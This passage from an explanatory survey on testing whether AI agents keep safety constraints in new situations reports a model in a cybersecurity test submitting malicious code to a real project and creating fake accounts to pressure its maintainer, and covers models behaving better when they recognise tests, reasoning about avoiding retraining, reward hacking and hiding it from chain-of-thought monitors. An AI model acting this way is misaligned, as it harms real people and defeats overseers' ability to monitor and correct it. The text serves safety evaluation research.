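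Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models on the visible reward. Before training, these models did badly and had no gap between visible and hidden reward, so training produced the gap. In two of three runs, a 7-billion-parameter model ended with a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. A 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 visible and 25 hidden, although its training stopped before it had fully converged. Çağatan and Zhao report a narrower gap for the larger model, but these rounded figures give a gap of 15 for both.

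More importantly, the larger model may have learned a different kind of policy. An agent that always crossed would average less than 35, because it would lose 30 points in half of its episodes. The larger model must therefore have avoided the tile in many supervised episodes, and its scores are close to the supervised avoider's 42 and 27. It looks much safer than the smaller model on hidden reward alone, but it may have become safer only under supervision. Separate crossing rates for supervised and unsupervised episodes would show whether this is the case.

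Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to poor exploration, saying that the models find a rewarding strategy immediately and stop trying others. They tried giving credit for individual steps, encouraging exploration in the prompt, showing the model more of its history and rewarding randomness, but none of these solved the problem. In the absent supervisor world, even perfect exploration would not have been enough, because a model that tried every route would learn that crossing gives more reward whenever the supervisor is away.

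One model got a good safety score by accident. In another of the gridworlds, the way to the goal leads through a tile marked I, which has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode. The agent can disable the tile by detouring to press a button, but the designers want it to leave the button alone. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a hidden reward of 41.3, the highest of the four models, and a visible reward of −1.6. In its written reasoning, it mistook the tile for an item to collect, and when the tile stopped it, it concluded that it had picked the item up. If it had recognized that the tile could interrupt it, it might have pressed the button.

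### A test with a real person in it

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

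In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. During the run, the model referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether this mistake explained the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code, removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated, and inserted up to 16 pieces of information stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and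 that the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue, while a second model simulated the outside world so that nothing the first model did reached anyone.

Once there were about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when the researchers asked it directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The 95% lower bound on its rate of attack in that situation is 89%, by the same reasoning as the bound for a clean record. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

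By the standard of dependence, the model's restraint therefore responded mainly to the explicit prohibition and hardly at all to the hazard that would justify it, which here was harm to a real person. A designer who relied on such a model would have to foresee and forbid each hazard, and even an explicit prohibition failed in three runs.

The replay doesn't measure how often a model would begin an attack, because the attack was already under way in the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues also counted preparing for an attack as continuing it. A separate replay by Anthropic started from one point in the original run. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of those runs, compared with between 0 and 13% for three other models.

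Five other models in Järviniemi and colleagues' replay also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Only two of those five, along with Mythos 5, showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions when the question was just whether the maintainer was real. An evaluator who asked the models about the attack but didn't watch them act would have missed most of the problem.

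### Measuring recognition

A model can recognise a test in two ways. If it concludes that its surroundings are simulated, it may do things that it would not do to real people, and the test will overstate the danger. If it concludes that somebody is checking what it does, it may behave better than usual, and the test will understate the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues, who measured both in a larger test, call the first simulation awareness and the second evaluation awareness.

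They wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which a model works on a security exercise with a stated target and has already failed several times. For each of eight models, the table shows the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and the share in which it wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. The last column shows the main reason for holding back found in the models' written reasoning.

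| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% | Harmful or out of scope |
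| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |

The two models' clean records are not equally reassuring. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so it might attack if an attack were easier. The 8% figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs the model reached the limit on how much text it could process.

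GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model nearly always wrote that the results it saw were fabricated, and it may behave differently when it treats them as real. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, whether or not the targets existed.

A model's belief that it is in a simulation is also weak evidence that it is in one. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude was told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found simulation awareness in 0.76% of a model's real internal use. At that rate, a model would suspect a simulation in about 7,600 of every million real tasks.

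Evaluation awareness makes the bottom half of the table difficult to interpret. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less but suspected such a test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues do not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

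Mythos 5 attacked in about 61% of the runs where it did not suspect a test. Suppose a newer model attacks at the same rate when it does not recognise the test, and always behaves safely when it does. To match Opus 5's overall attack rate of 1%, it would have to recognise the test in about 98% of runs. If its true recognition rate were well below that, something else must have improved as well.

The true rate at which Mythos 5 recognised the tests is hard to establish. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time, though it had raised the idea unprompted in only 2% of runs. It may have recognised some tests without writing so, but the question may also have suggested the idea. Silent recognition that led to good behaviour can hardly account for all of the 45%, because Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of runs, which leaves only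 40% without an attack.

Average recognition rates can also mislead, because recognition varies between scenarios. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, considered that it might be in a test. The rate was highest in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown. The value of $r$ in the Bayesian calculation is therefore likely to be largest for the tests whose results matter most.

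An evaluator can check whether signs of a test affect what a model does by varying those signs while keeping the violation the same. This is better than comparing runs in which the model mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also be the ones in which the violation is most blatant, and a model might hold back for that reason alone.

Another option is to make the test hard to recognise and then check that it is. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test set-up whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. The April 2026 result covers only the models in the study, so an evaluator would need to repeat the check for each new model. UK AISI has advised caution about its own results because of growing evaluation awareness. In one of its tests, models received a task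 with sabotage already in progress. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did.

### Models that reason about their own training

A model that knows how training works might recognise training as well as tests. If it behaves well in training because it expects that training would otherwise change it, then its good training record, like good behaviour in a test it recognises, does not distinguish it from a genuinely safe model.

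Suppose a corridor agent can reason in writing. In one training episode, it writes that if it crossed the hazard, training would make later versions of it more cautious, and then it takes the detour. An agent could reason this way to protect a harmless goal or a harmful one, and it would take the same route in both cases.

The written argument may not have influenced the route. The agent could have taken the detour because it earns more reward, and written reasoning is an uncertain guide to what caused an action. It would be more informative to restart the episode many times from the same point, sometimes adding a statement that the route would not affect training. If the agent crossed the hazard more often after that statement, its expectations about training probably influenced its choice of route.

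### Concealment, association or neither

Behaviour that changes under observation can look like deliberate concealment, in which the agent recognises a test, predicts the consequences of a violation and behaves well to avoid them. It can also occur because the agent has learned to associate test-like inputs with caution, as the colour avoider did with red. Association is enough to explain the behaviour of the agents that Leike and colleagues trained, because the penalty depended on a visible signal and the agents could learn to use it without any idea of a supervisor who might be deceived.

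Neither explanation fits the Mythos 5 incident well. The model deceived the maintainer, but there is little sign that it was trying to impress its evaluators. It attacked during an evaluation and rarely raised the possibility that anyone was checking its alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues think it engaged in something like motivated reasoning, judging the evidence in a way that favored the conclusion that would let it finish the task.

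They support this with a list of 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use such assistants. Another was that the date was 2026, which models took as proof that the environment was artificial. Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

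That last point is weaker than it looks because the maintainer was real, so sound arguments were available only for the right answer. A replay in which the maintainer really was part of the exercise would be a useful control. If Mythos 5 then gave bad arguments for thinking the maintainer was real, its reasoning would be poor in general rather than biased towards finishing the task.

Concealment, association and real improvement are all still possible for the newer models. One way to tell them apart is to keep the usual sign of a test but change what it implies. Suppose the corridor agent can read, and the designer puts up a notice about the camera.

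| Test level | Hazard avoider | Agent that associates the light with caution | Agent that avoids getting caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on, notice says the camera is not recording | Detour | Detour | Crosses the hazard |
| Light off, notice says a hidden camera is recording | Detour | Crosses the hazard | Detour |

These predictions assume that the agent believes the notice. An agent that wanted to avoid getting caught might suspect that the first notice was part of the test and take the detour on both levels, as the hazard avoider would. This is realistic, because Mythos 5 sometimes kept describing the maintainer as simulated after being told otherwise. A detour on both levels is therefore only moderate evidence that the agent is a hazard avoider, but an agent that crosses on either level is not one.

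## Examining the network and the written reasoning

The agent that mistakes hazards for walls could pass every test described so far, but an engineer who examined its network might find that hazard cells and wall cells produce the same internal signal. Internal evidence can show whether an agent represents the hazard at all, and whether that representation or some other feature causes it to avoid the hazard.

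### A policy that can be read outright

The easiest policy to inspect is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduces SYMPOL, which trains such a tree directly by reinforcement learning. Its case study, repeated in Marton's *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), uses a small grid where the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava is always in the same cells. The agent sees only the cells near it, and each question in the tree is whether one of those cells contains a particular object, such as lava.

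The agent solved this grid consistently, and its tree showed how it did so before anyone tested it on a new level. The agent kept an empty cell on its left, which made it follow the wall. It didn't step into lava, but it had no rule for getting around it.

When the researchers in the case study moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck at the lava. In one level, it walked past the goal, which was directly to its left, before getting stuck. The case study presents this as goal misgeneralisation, but the agent stayed out of the lava in its new positions, so it had learned to avoid lava better than it had learned to reach the goal. Neural networks trained on the same grid also got stuck, and nobody could have predicted that by inspecting them.

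The researchers then retrained the tree on levels with random goal and lava positions, and it solved those levels. They describe the new policy as avoiding lava and walls and walking into the goal. In almost every branch of the code they print for it, the agent moves forward only after checking that the next cell is the goal or is free of lava. But when there is a wall two cells ahead, the goal is diagonally ahead to the right, and the cell on the right isn't lava, the agent moves forward even if the next cell is lava.

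The researchers' levels may never have contained this arrangement, and random testing could take a long time to produce it, but anyone who reads the tree can find it in a few minutes. The tree also provides evidence about persistence. None of its questions concerns route length or any reward other than the goal, so a longer detour would not make the agent cross the lava.

Few agents are this easy to read. The grid labelled the lava cells, so the agent didn't have to recognise lava by its colour or shape. Trees also do badly at some tasks. In a simulated moon landing, a neural network averaged 241 points and SYMPOL's tree averaged −57.

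The usual alternative is to train a network and then fit a tree to its actions. In the moon landing, two such trees scored an average of −150 and −197, so they clearly did not copy the network faithfully. Even a tree that perfectly copied the network's behaviour on the training levels would not show whether the agent had learned the constraint, because all the corridor agents take the same steps there and the same tree would fit all of them.

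### Obstacle detectors in CoinRun

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for representations of hazards inside a neural network that plays CoinRun. The network takes a small picture of the game and outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the agent's chance of completing the level. The agent failed about one level in 200.

They first measured how much each activation in a hidden layer contributed to that estimate. Let $a$ be the layer's activations and $F(a)$ the estimate that the rest of the network computes from them. The contributions are

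$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\,d\alpha,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry. The contributions add up to $F(a) - F(0)$, so each one is a share of the estimate. The researchers then grouped them into a few features. One feature responded to buzzsaws, which the agent has to dodge, and others responded to coins and to moving enemies.

These features helped explain individual failures. In one, a failure of capability, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The network has no memory, so the agent drifted too far right and hit the buzzsaw when it reappeared. In another case, the network misidentified the agent's own crouching figure as a buzzsaw, and its estimate of success fell from 94% to 85% for one step.

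To find out whether the agent used the buzzsaw feature, Hilton and colleagues removed it. If $v$ is the direction in the layer's activations that corresponds to the feature, then multiplying the next layer's weights by

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{T}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

deletes whatever lies along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. They ran the original and edited networks on 10,000 levels each and recorded what the agent hit when it failed.

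| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common, while the rate of other failures stayed about the same. If the edit had just damaged the network in general, other failures should have become more common too. The feature therefore causes some of the agent's avoidance of buzzsaws.

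The last row shows that the feature causes only part of the avoidance. When the buzzsaws were invisible, the agent hit them in 32.20% of levels. Removing the feature produced only about 39% of the increase in collisions caused by invisibility, and repeated editing reached about 50% at most without harming the agent's other abilities. Hilton and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which an engineer who stopped after finding this feature would miss.

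This is good evidence of dependence, because the agent avoids buzzsaws by detecting them, but it isn't evidence of persistence. The game gives reward only for the coin, so hitting a buzzsaw lowers the agent's return only because the agent then misses the coin. An agent that would accept a collision for enough reward could have the same buzzsaw feature, and removing the feature would also make that agent hit buzzsaws.

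Mini and colleagues looked for a representation of a goal, rather than a hazard, in a network with 3.5 million parameters trained on 100,000 mazes. They found 11 channels, each a grid of activations, that tracked the position of the cheese the agent was meant to reach. By changing these activations, they could partly control where the agent went. The same agent often went to the corner instead of the cheese. An agent can therefore represent the intended goal, use that representation and still follow another rule in some levels.

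### Decoding and use

An easier way to look for the hazard in the network is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the hazard's position from the network's activations. If the probe works on new levels, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. The route follower's network receives the whole picture, so a probe on an early layer could locate the hazard almost perfectly even if the later layers made no use of its position.

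To test whether the agent uses a representation, an engineer has to change it and watch what the agent does. In the corridor, the engineer could run the agent with the hazard in the top row and save the activations that represent the hazard's position, then run it with the hazard in the middle row and overwrite those activations with the saved ones. The picture would show a hazard in the middle row, but the later layers would receive the activations for a hazard in the top row.

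| Agent | Could a probe locate the hazard? | Route after overwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard avoider | Yes | Middle row, enters hazard |
| Route follower | Possibly | Top row, as usual |
| Price payer | Yes | Middle row, enters hazard |
| Agent that mistakes hazards for walls | Yes | Middle row, enters hazard |

This exposes an agent that only follows a fixed route, but moving the hazard does too and is much easier. Internal evidence is more useful where the engineer can learn little from behaviour. For example, the engineer could replace the agent's internal signal for a hazard with its signal for a wall in the same cell. If this didn't change the agent's behaviour in any level, including ones with a large bonus past the hazard, the agent probably treats hazards and walls as the same thing.

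The engineer could also try this with the supervised avoider. They would first have to find the activations that represent the camera light, which is the difficult part, and could then overwrite them with the values for a light that is off. This would be most helpful with an agent that discounts what it reads about the camera, because the engineer wouldn't have to build a convincing unsupervised level.

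An agent may still use information about the hazard even if an edit has no effect. Suppose a network has two hazard detectors, and either one is enough to make the agent turn away. Removing one at a time would change nothing, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that the agent uses neither. An edit that does have an effect can also mislead, because it may push the network into a state that no picture would produce. A useful control is to remove an arbitrary direction from the same layer and check that the agent still avoids the hazard.

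Measuring contributions without editing anything is less reliable. Hilton and colleagues point out that every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the network's estimate of the agent's chance of success should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both methods would produce the same estimates on every training level, but different estimates if someone moved the coin.

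Maps of the pixels that influence an agent have a similar weakness. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) used such maps to investigate whether agents made decisions for the right reasons. The Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle illustrate that a map can look reasonable without showing whether an agent's reasons are right.

### Inputs that activate other parts of the network

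Hilton and colleagues identified their features from a few thousand pictures of the agent playing ordinary levels, so they would have missed any feature that mattered only in other kinds of levels. Even in ordinary play, the features could fail to account for unusual moments. For example, when the network misidentified the agent as a buzzsaw, most features made large positive and negative contributions. In such cases, a significant part of the total often came from outside the identified features.

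If an engineer studies the supervised avoider only on levels where the camera light is on, they will find a hazard representation in its activations, and editing that representation will show that it drives the avoidance. Both findings are correct, but the part of the network that makes the agent ignore hazards when the light is off may never have been active. In a decision tree, the engineer could read the corresponding branch even if the agent had never used it. A network's weights also contain its whole policy, but nobody can read them in the same way, and Hilton and colleagues accept that explaining every essential feature may be impossible in large networks. Engineers should therefore repeat the internal analysis on levels where rival explanations predict different behaviour.

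Varied training seems to make networks easier to interpret. Hilton and colleagues trained CoinRun networks on seven different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number, and two researchers judged how many of each network's features made sense. The table gives the averages.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
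| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels, so the training score did not reveal these differences. One network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many steps remained until the end, and its features picked out irrelevant background objects. Hilton and colleagues suggest that training does not push a network to develop general features, such as one for buzzsaws, when memorising details works just as well.

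The judgements of readability were rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features readable and the other only 8.75%. The researchers could also sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, which may have biased their judgements. Still, the trend is large enough that an unreadable network is a mild warning that the agent may not cope with new levels.

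A feature that people can interpret may still depend on a regularity in the training levels. CoinRun varies the layout of its levels but uses only a few visual patterns, and the network's early layers seemed mostly to have memorised combinations of colours. Its buzzsaw feature worked in new layouts but might not respond to a buzzsaw of another colour.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and an evaluator can read this reasoning much more easily than activations. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one model to read another's reasoning and look for reward hacking, which means earning reward through a shortcut that the designers didn't intend. They found that this can work far better than monitoring only actions and outputs. The models often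 stated their plans explicitly, as in "Let's hack", an example from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025).

A model can also use information without mentioning it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

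An explanation that doesn't mention a hint can still be accurate in other respects. Exame also reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that didn't mention the hint passed other tests of faithfulness. To test whether a particular sentence mattered, an evaluator can delete it, much as they would overwrite an activation, then let the model continue from there and see whether its action changes.

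An evaluator can also infer less from a missing admission if the model can keep things out of its reasoning. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, researchers gave more than 13 models instructions such as answering a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in their reasoning. Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, with most below 10%. However, Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have more control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not exist yet.

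A model may also not need to write its reasoning down. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that OpenAI's model Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics problems "entirely in its head". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google's model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but that this makes it worse at hard tasks. If the written reasoning doesn't mention a violation, that is therefore better evidence against one that takes long planning, such as a complicated cyberattack, than against one that takes very little thought, such as crossing a hazard cell.

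### Training that changes what a model writes

Training can make written reasoning less informative without making the model safer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, uses an existing training run to estimate the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

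If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention would rise from about 11 to about 46. Someone who judged the model by how often its reasoning used hacking vocabulary would have thought the problem had more than halved.

In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the training process, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change. The run was small and was not used to train any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs. But OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the model to hide its intent.

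Written reasoning can become misleading even when training does not penalise it directly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a model trained with a common penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The model learned to exploit flaws in its reward, but its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. An evaluator therefore needs to know how the model was trained, including any penalty that could have affected the reasoning indirectly.

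Training can also make a model's written reasoning more likely to reveal what influenced its answers. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues tested this in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*. They first taught a model to acknowledge when a hint had influenced it, then trained it on tasks that rewarded wrong answers suggested by hints. By the end, 6% of its responses took a shortcut without acknowledging it, compared with 88% for a model without the first stage. The improvement came largely from acknowledging the influence of hints, which the model did 94% of the time. This made its reasoning better evidence, but the model still took shortcuts.

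Even complete reasoning can mislead a reader. In a simulated security exercise that Exame describes, the UK AI Security Institute used GPT-6.2 Astra to check records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. The checker missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it judged from the actions alone, and 51% when it also received the full reasoning. OpenAI, which published the figures, did not explain the difference or give the number of records. One possible reason is that the reasoning contained plausible excuses, like Mythos 5's argument that the maintainer wasn't real. To guard against this, an evaluator can have one reader judge the actions alone and another judge them with the reasoning, then investigate every case that either reader flags.

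## Training agents so that the constraint carries over

If a test shows that an agent relies on the wrong feature, the designer can add training levels where that feature misleads it, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin in 2% of levels. This works only if the designer knows which feature to vary. Otherwise, an algorithm can search for the levels where the agent does worst, and the designer can train the agent on those.

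### Minimax regret

A low return may only mean that a level is hard, so the search uses expected regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

The route follower's regret is 0 on the five original training levels, 4 on a level without a hazard, and 34 when the hazard is in the top row. Ordinary training keeps average regret low on a fixed distribution of levels. Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy that does best on its own worst distribution:

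$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda G^R(\pi;\Lambda),$$

where $\Lambda$ can be any distribution over the available levels. In practice, a second algorithm, the adversary, keeps choosing levels with high regret while the agent trains on them. Against the route follower, it would choose a hazard in the top row every time.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that this training objective rules out the failure that average return allows. Suppose a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest that any policy can achieve. Then, for every distribution over the same levels,

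$$V^R(\pi;\text{deployment}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\text{deployment}) - \varepsilon.$$

A policy that can see the whole level could act optimally on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within the tolerance therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on its worst distribution, and so at most $\varepsilon$ on the deployment distribution.

When 1% of training levels had the hazard in the top row, the route follower lost only 0.34 points on average, so a training process with a tolerance of 0.34 could accept it. Its worst-case regret is 34, a hundred times that tolerance, no matter how rare the top-row levels are in the original distribution.

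A policy within the tolerance can still enter hazards occasionally. On the original levels, crossing the hazard scores 26 points less than the detour, so a tolerance of 0.34 allows crossings in up to 1.3% of episodes. With a penalty of 3,000, the same tolerance would allow about one crossing in 8,800 episodes, but training might not reach it with such a large penalty.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every distribution must be within $\varepsilon$ of minimax regret. If the adversary finds levels whose regret is only within $\eta$ of the worst case, the guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + \eta$.

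Training on the levels with the lowest return would not give this guarantee. Suppose one level has its goal 40 steps away, so that no policy can score more than 10 there. The route follower also scores 10 when the hazard is in the top row. An adversary that selects only for low return would rank these two levels equally, even though the agent could gain 34 points on the top-row level and nothing on the long one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents this way, the agents did not perform well on any levels.

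The guarantee is also weaker if the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose the corridor agent must choose a row without knowing which one contains the hazard. The direct path has a regret of 26 if the hazard is in the middle row, and the detour has a regret of 34 if it is in the top row. The minimax policy takes the detour 43% of the time, which gives a regret of about 14.7 in both cases. If the hazard is always in the middle row in deployment, this policy crosses the hazard in 57% of episodes, while the route follower never does.

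### Adversarial levels in three maze games

In their three maze games, Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared training on randomly drawn levels with training on levels from two kinds of adversary. The simpler adversary stores 4,096 levels, estimates the agent's regret on newly drawn levels, and replaces stored levels with new ones that have higher regret. The other also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point.

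Both adversaries need a value for the best possible return on each level. The researchers either calculated it by solving the maze or estimated it from the highest return any version of the agent had achieved there. The calculation is rarely possible outside simple games.

In the game where the cheese usually lies in the corner, random training needed about 10% of levels to have the cheese elsewhere before it produced agents that went to the cheese. Every adversarial method produced such agents with 1%. The editing adversary with calculated regret worked in all three games at every positive share the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000. Adversarial training took about twice as long in two of the games, because the adversary also runs the agent on levels it then rejects.

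Each of the other adversarial methods failed when the share of distinguishing levels fell below a certain point. In the game with keys and chests, the editing adversary that used estimated regret did worse than random training. Chests are scarce on the distinguishing levels, so an agent seldom gets a high return there by chance, and the highest recorded return is far below the maximum possible. The adversary therefore underestimates the regret and skips the levels the agent most needs to train on.

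The same thing could happen in the corridor. If the agent has always taken the top row, its highest recorded return with a hazard there is 10. The estimated regret is then 0, and the adversary discards the level.

Some agents had blind spots even when their average returns were good. The researchers tested agents on 122 versions of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese, and found isolated positions where agents did badly. For a safety constraint, a blind spot could be a place where the agent walks into a hazard.

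### Two assumptions about the levels

The theorem covers only levels that the adversary can reach. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so no method worked when the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese anywhere, the editing adversary succeeded even without distinguishing levels in the original distribution. An editor that can put the corridor's hazard in any open cell can therefore expose the route follower even if no one thought to design a level that would.

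The other assumption is that the reward is correct on the distinguishing levels. Where the reward favours crossing, an adversary does more harm than random training because it selects those levels. The hazard avoider has a regret of 4 when the detour takes 40 steps and 74 when there is a 100-point bonus past the hazard, so the adversary would pick the bonus levels and train the agent to cross. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in rare situations and leave the problem to future work.

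A penalty of more than 134 points would prevent this on levels with detours of up to 40 steps and bonuses of up to 100 points, but it might not on a level with a bonus of 1,000.

### Does safety transfer less well than skill?

An agent that becomes less safe in a new environment may simply be worse at everything there. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents in one environment and tested their skill in four others. Training a small model in a simulated web shop raised its score there from 15 to 88, but its scores elsewhere by an average of only 6 points. Training a larger model in a grid world lowered its shop score from 29 to 10.

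In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety, to test whether safety is harder to transfer. They suspected that the correct behaviour changes more abruptly between tasks when it also has to be safe.

For example, suppose a drone starts south of a tall building and its target is somewhere to the north. If the drone can ignore the building, the direction it should fly changes gradually as the target's position shifts from west to east. If it has to avoid the building, its route switches at some point from passing on the west to passing on the east, so two nearly identical targets can require very different routes. This makes it harder for an agent that has learned the routes to a few targets to work out the routes to others.

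The Lipschitz constant measures how abruptly a function $f$ can change:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \sup_{x \ne y} \frac{\lVert f(x) - f(y) \rVert}{\lVert x - y \rVert}.$$

Here $x$ and $y$ describe two tasks, and $f$ gives the correct controller for each. With a larger constant, the examples an agent has seen provide less information about a nearby new task.

Slutzky and colleagues proved a result about this constant for systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state, the action and a disturbance. In their theorem, a safe controller is one that performs as well as possible under the worst disturbances. Under certain technical conditions,

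$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \ge \frac{\alpha^3}{\lVert A\rVert\,(2 + 4\lVert B\rVert^2 \lVert R^{-1}\rVert)}\;\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}),$$

where $K$ maps each task to its controller, $A$ describes how the current state affects the next one, $B$ describes the effect of actions, $R$ sets how much actions cost, and $\alpha$ is at most 1 and depends on how these three matrices line up. If $\alpha$, $\lVert B\rVert$ and $\lVert R^{-1}\rVert$ are all 1, the fraction is $1/(6\lVert A\rVert)$. With $\lVert A\rVert = 0.05$, the safe controller's constant is at least 3.3 times as large. With $\lVert A\rVert = 0.25$, the theorem guarantees only two thirds, which leaves open whether safety makes the function more abrupt at all. In the researchers' numerical estimates, however, the safe constant was consistently larger.

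They then measured how far the agents' actions differed from their teacher's on training tasks and on new ones.

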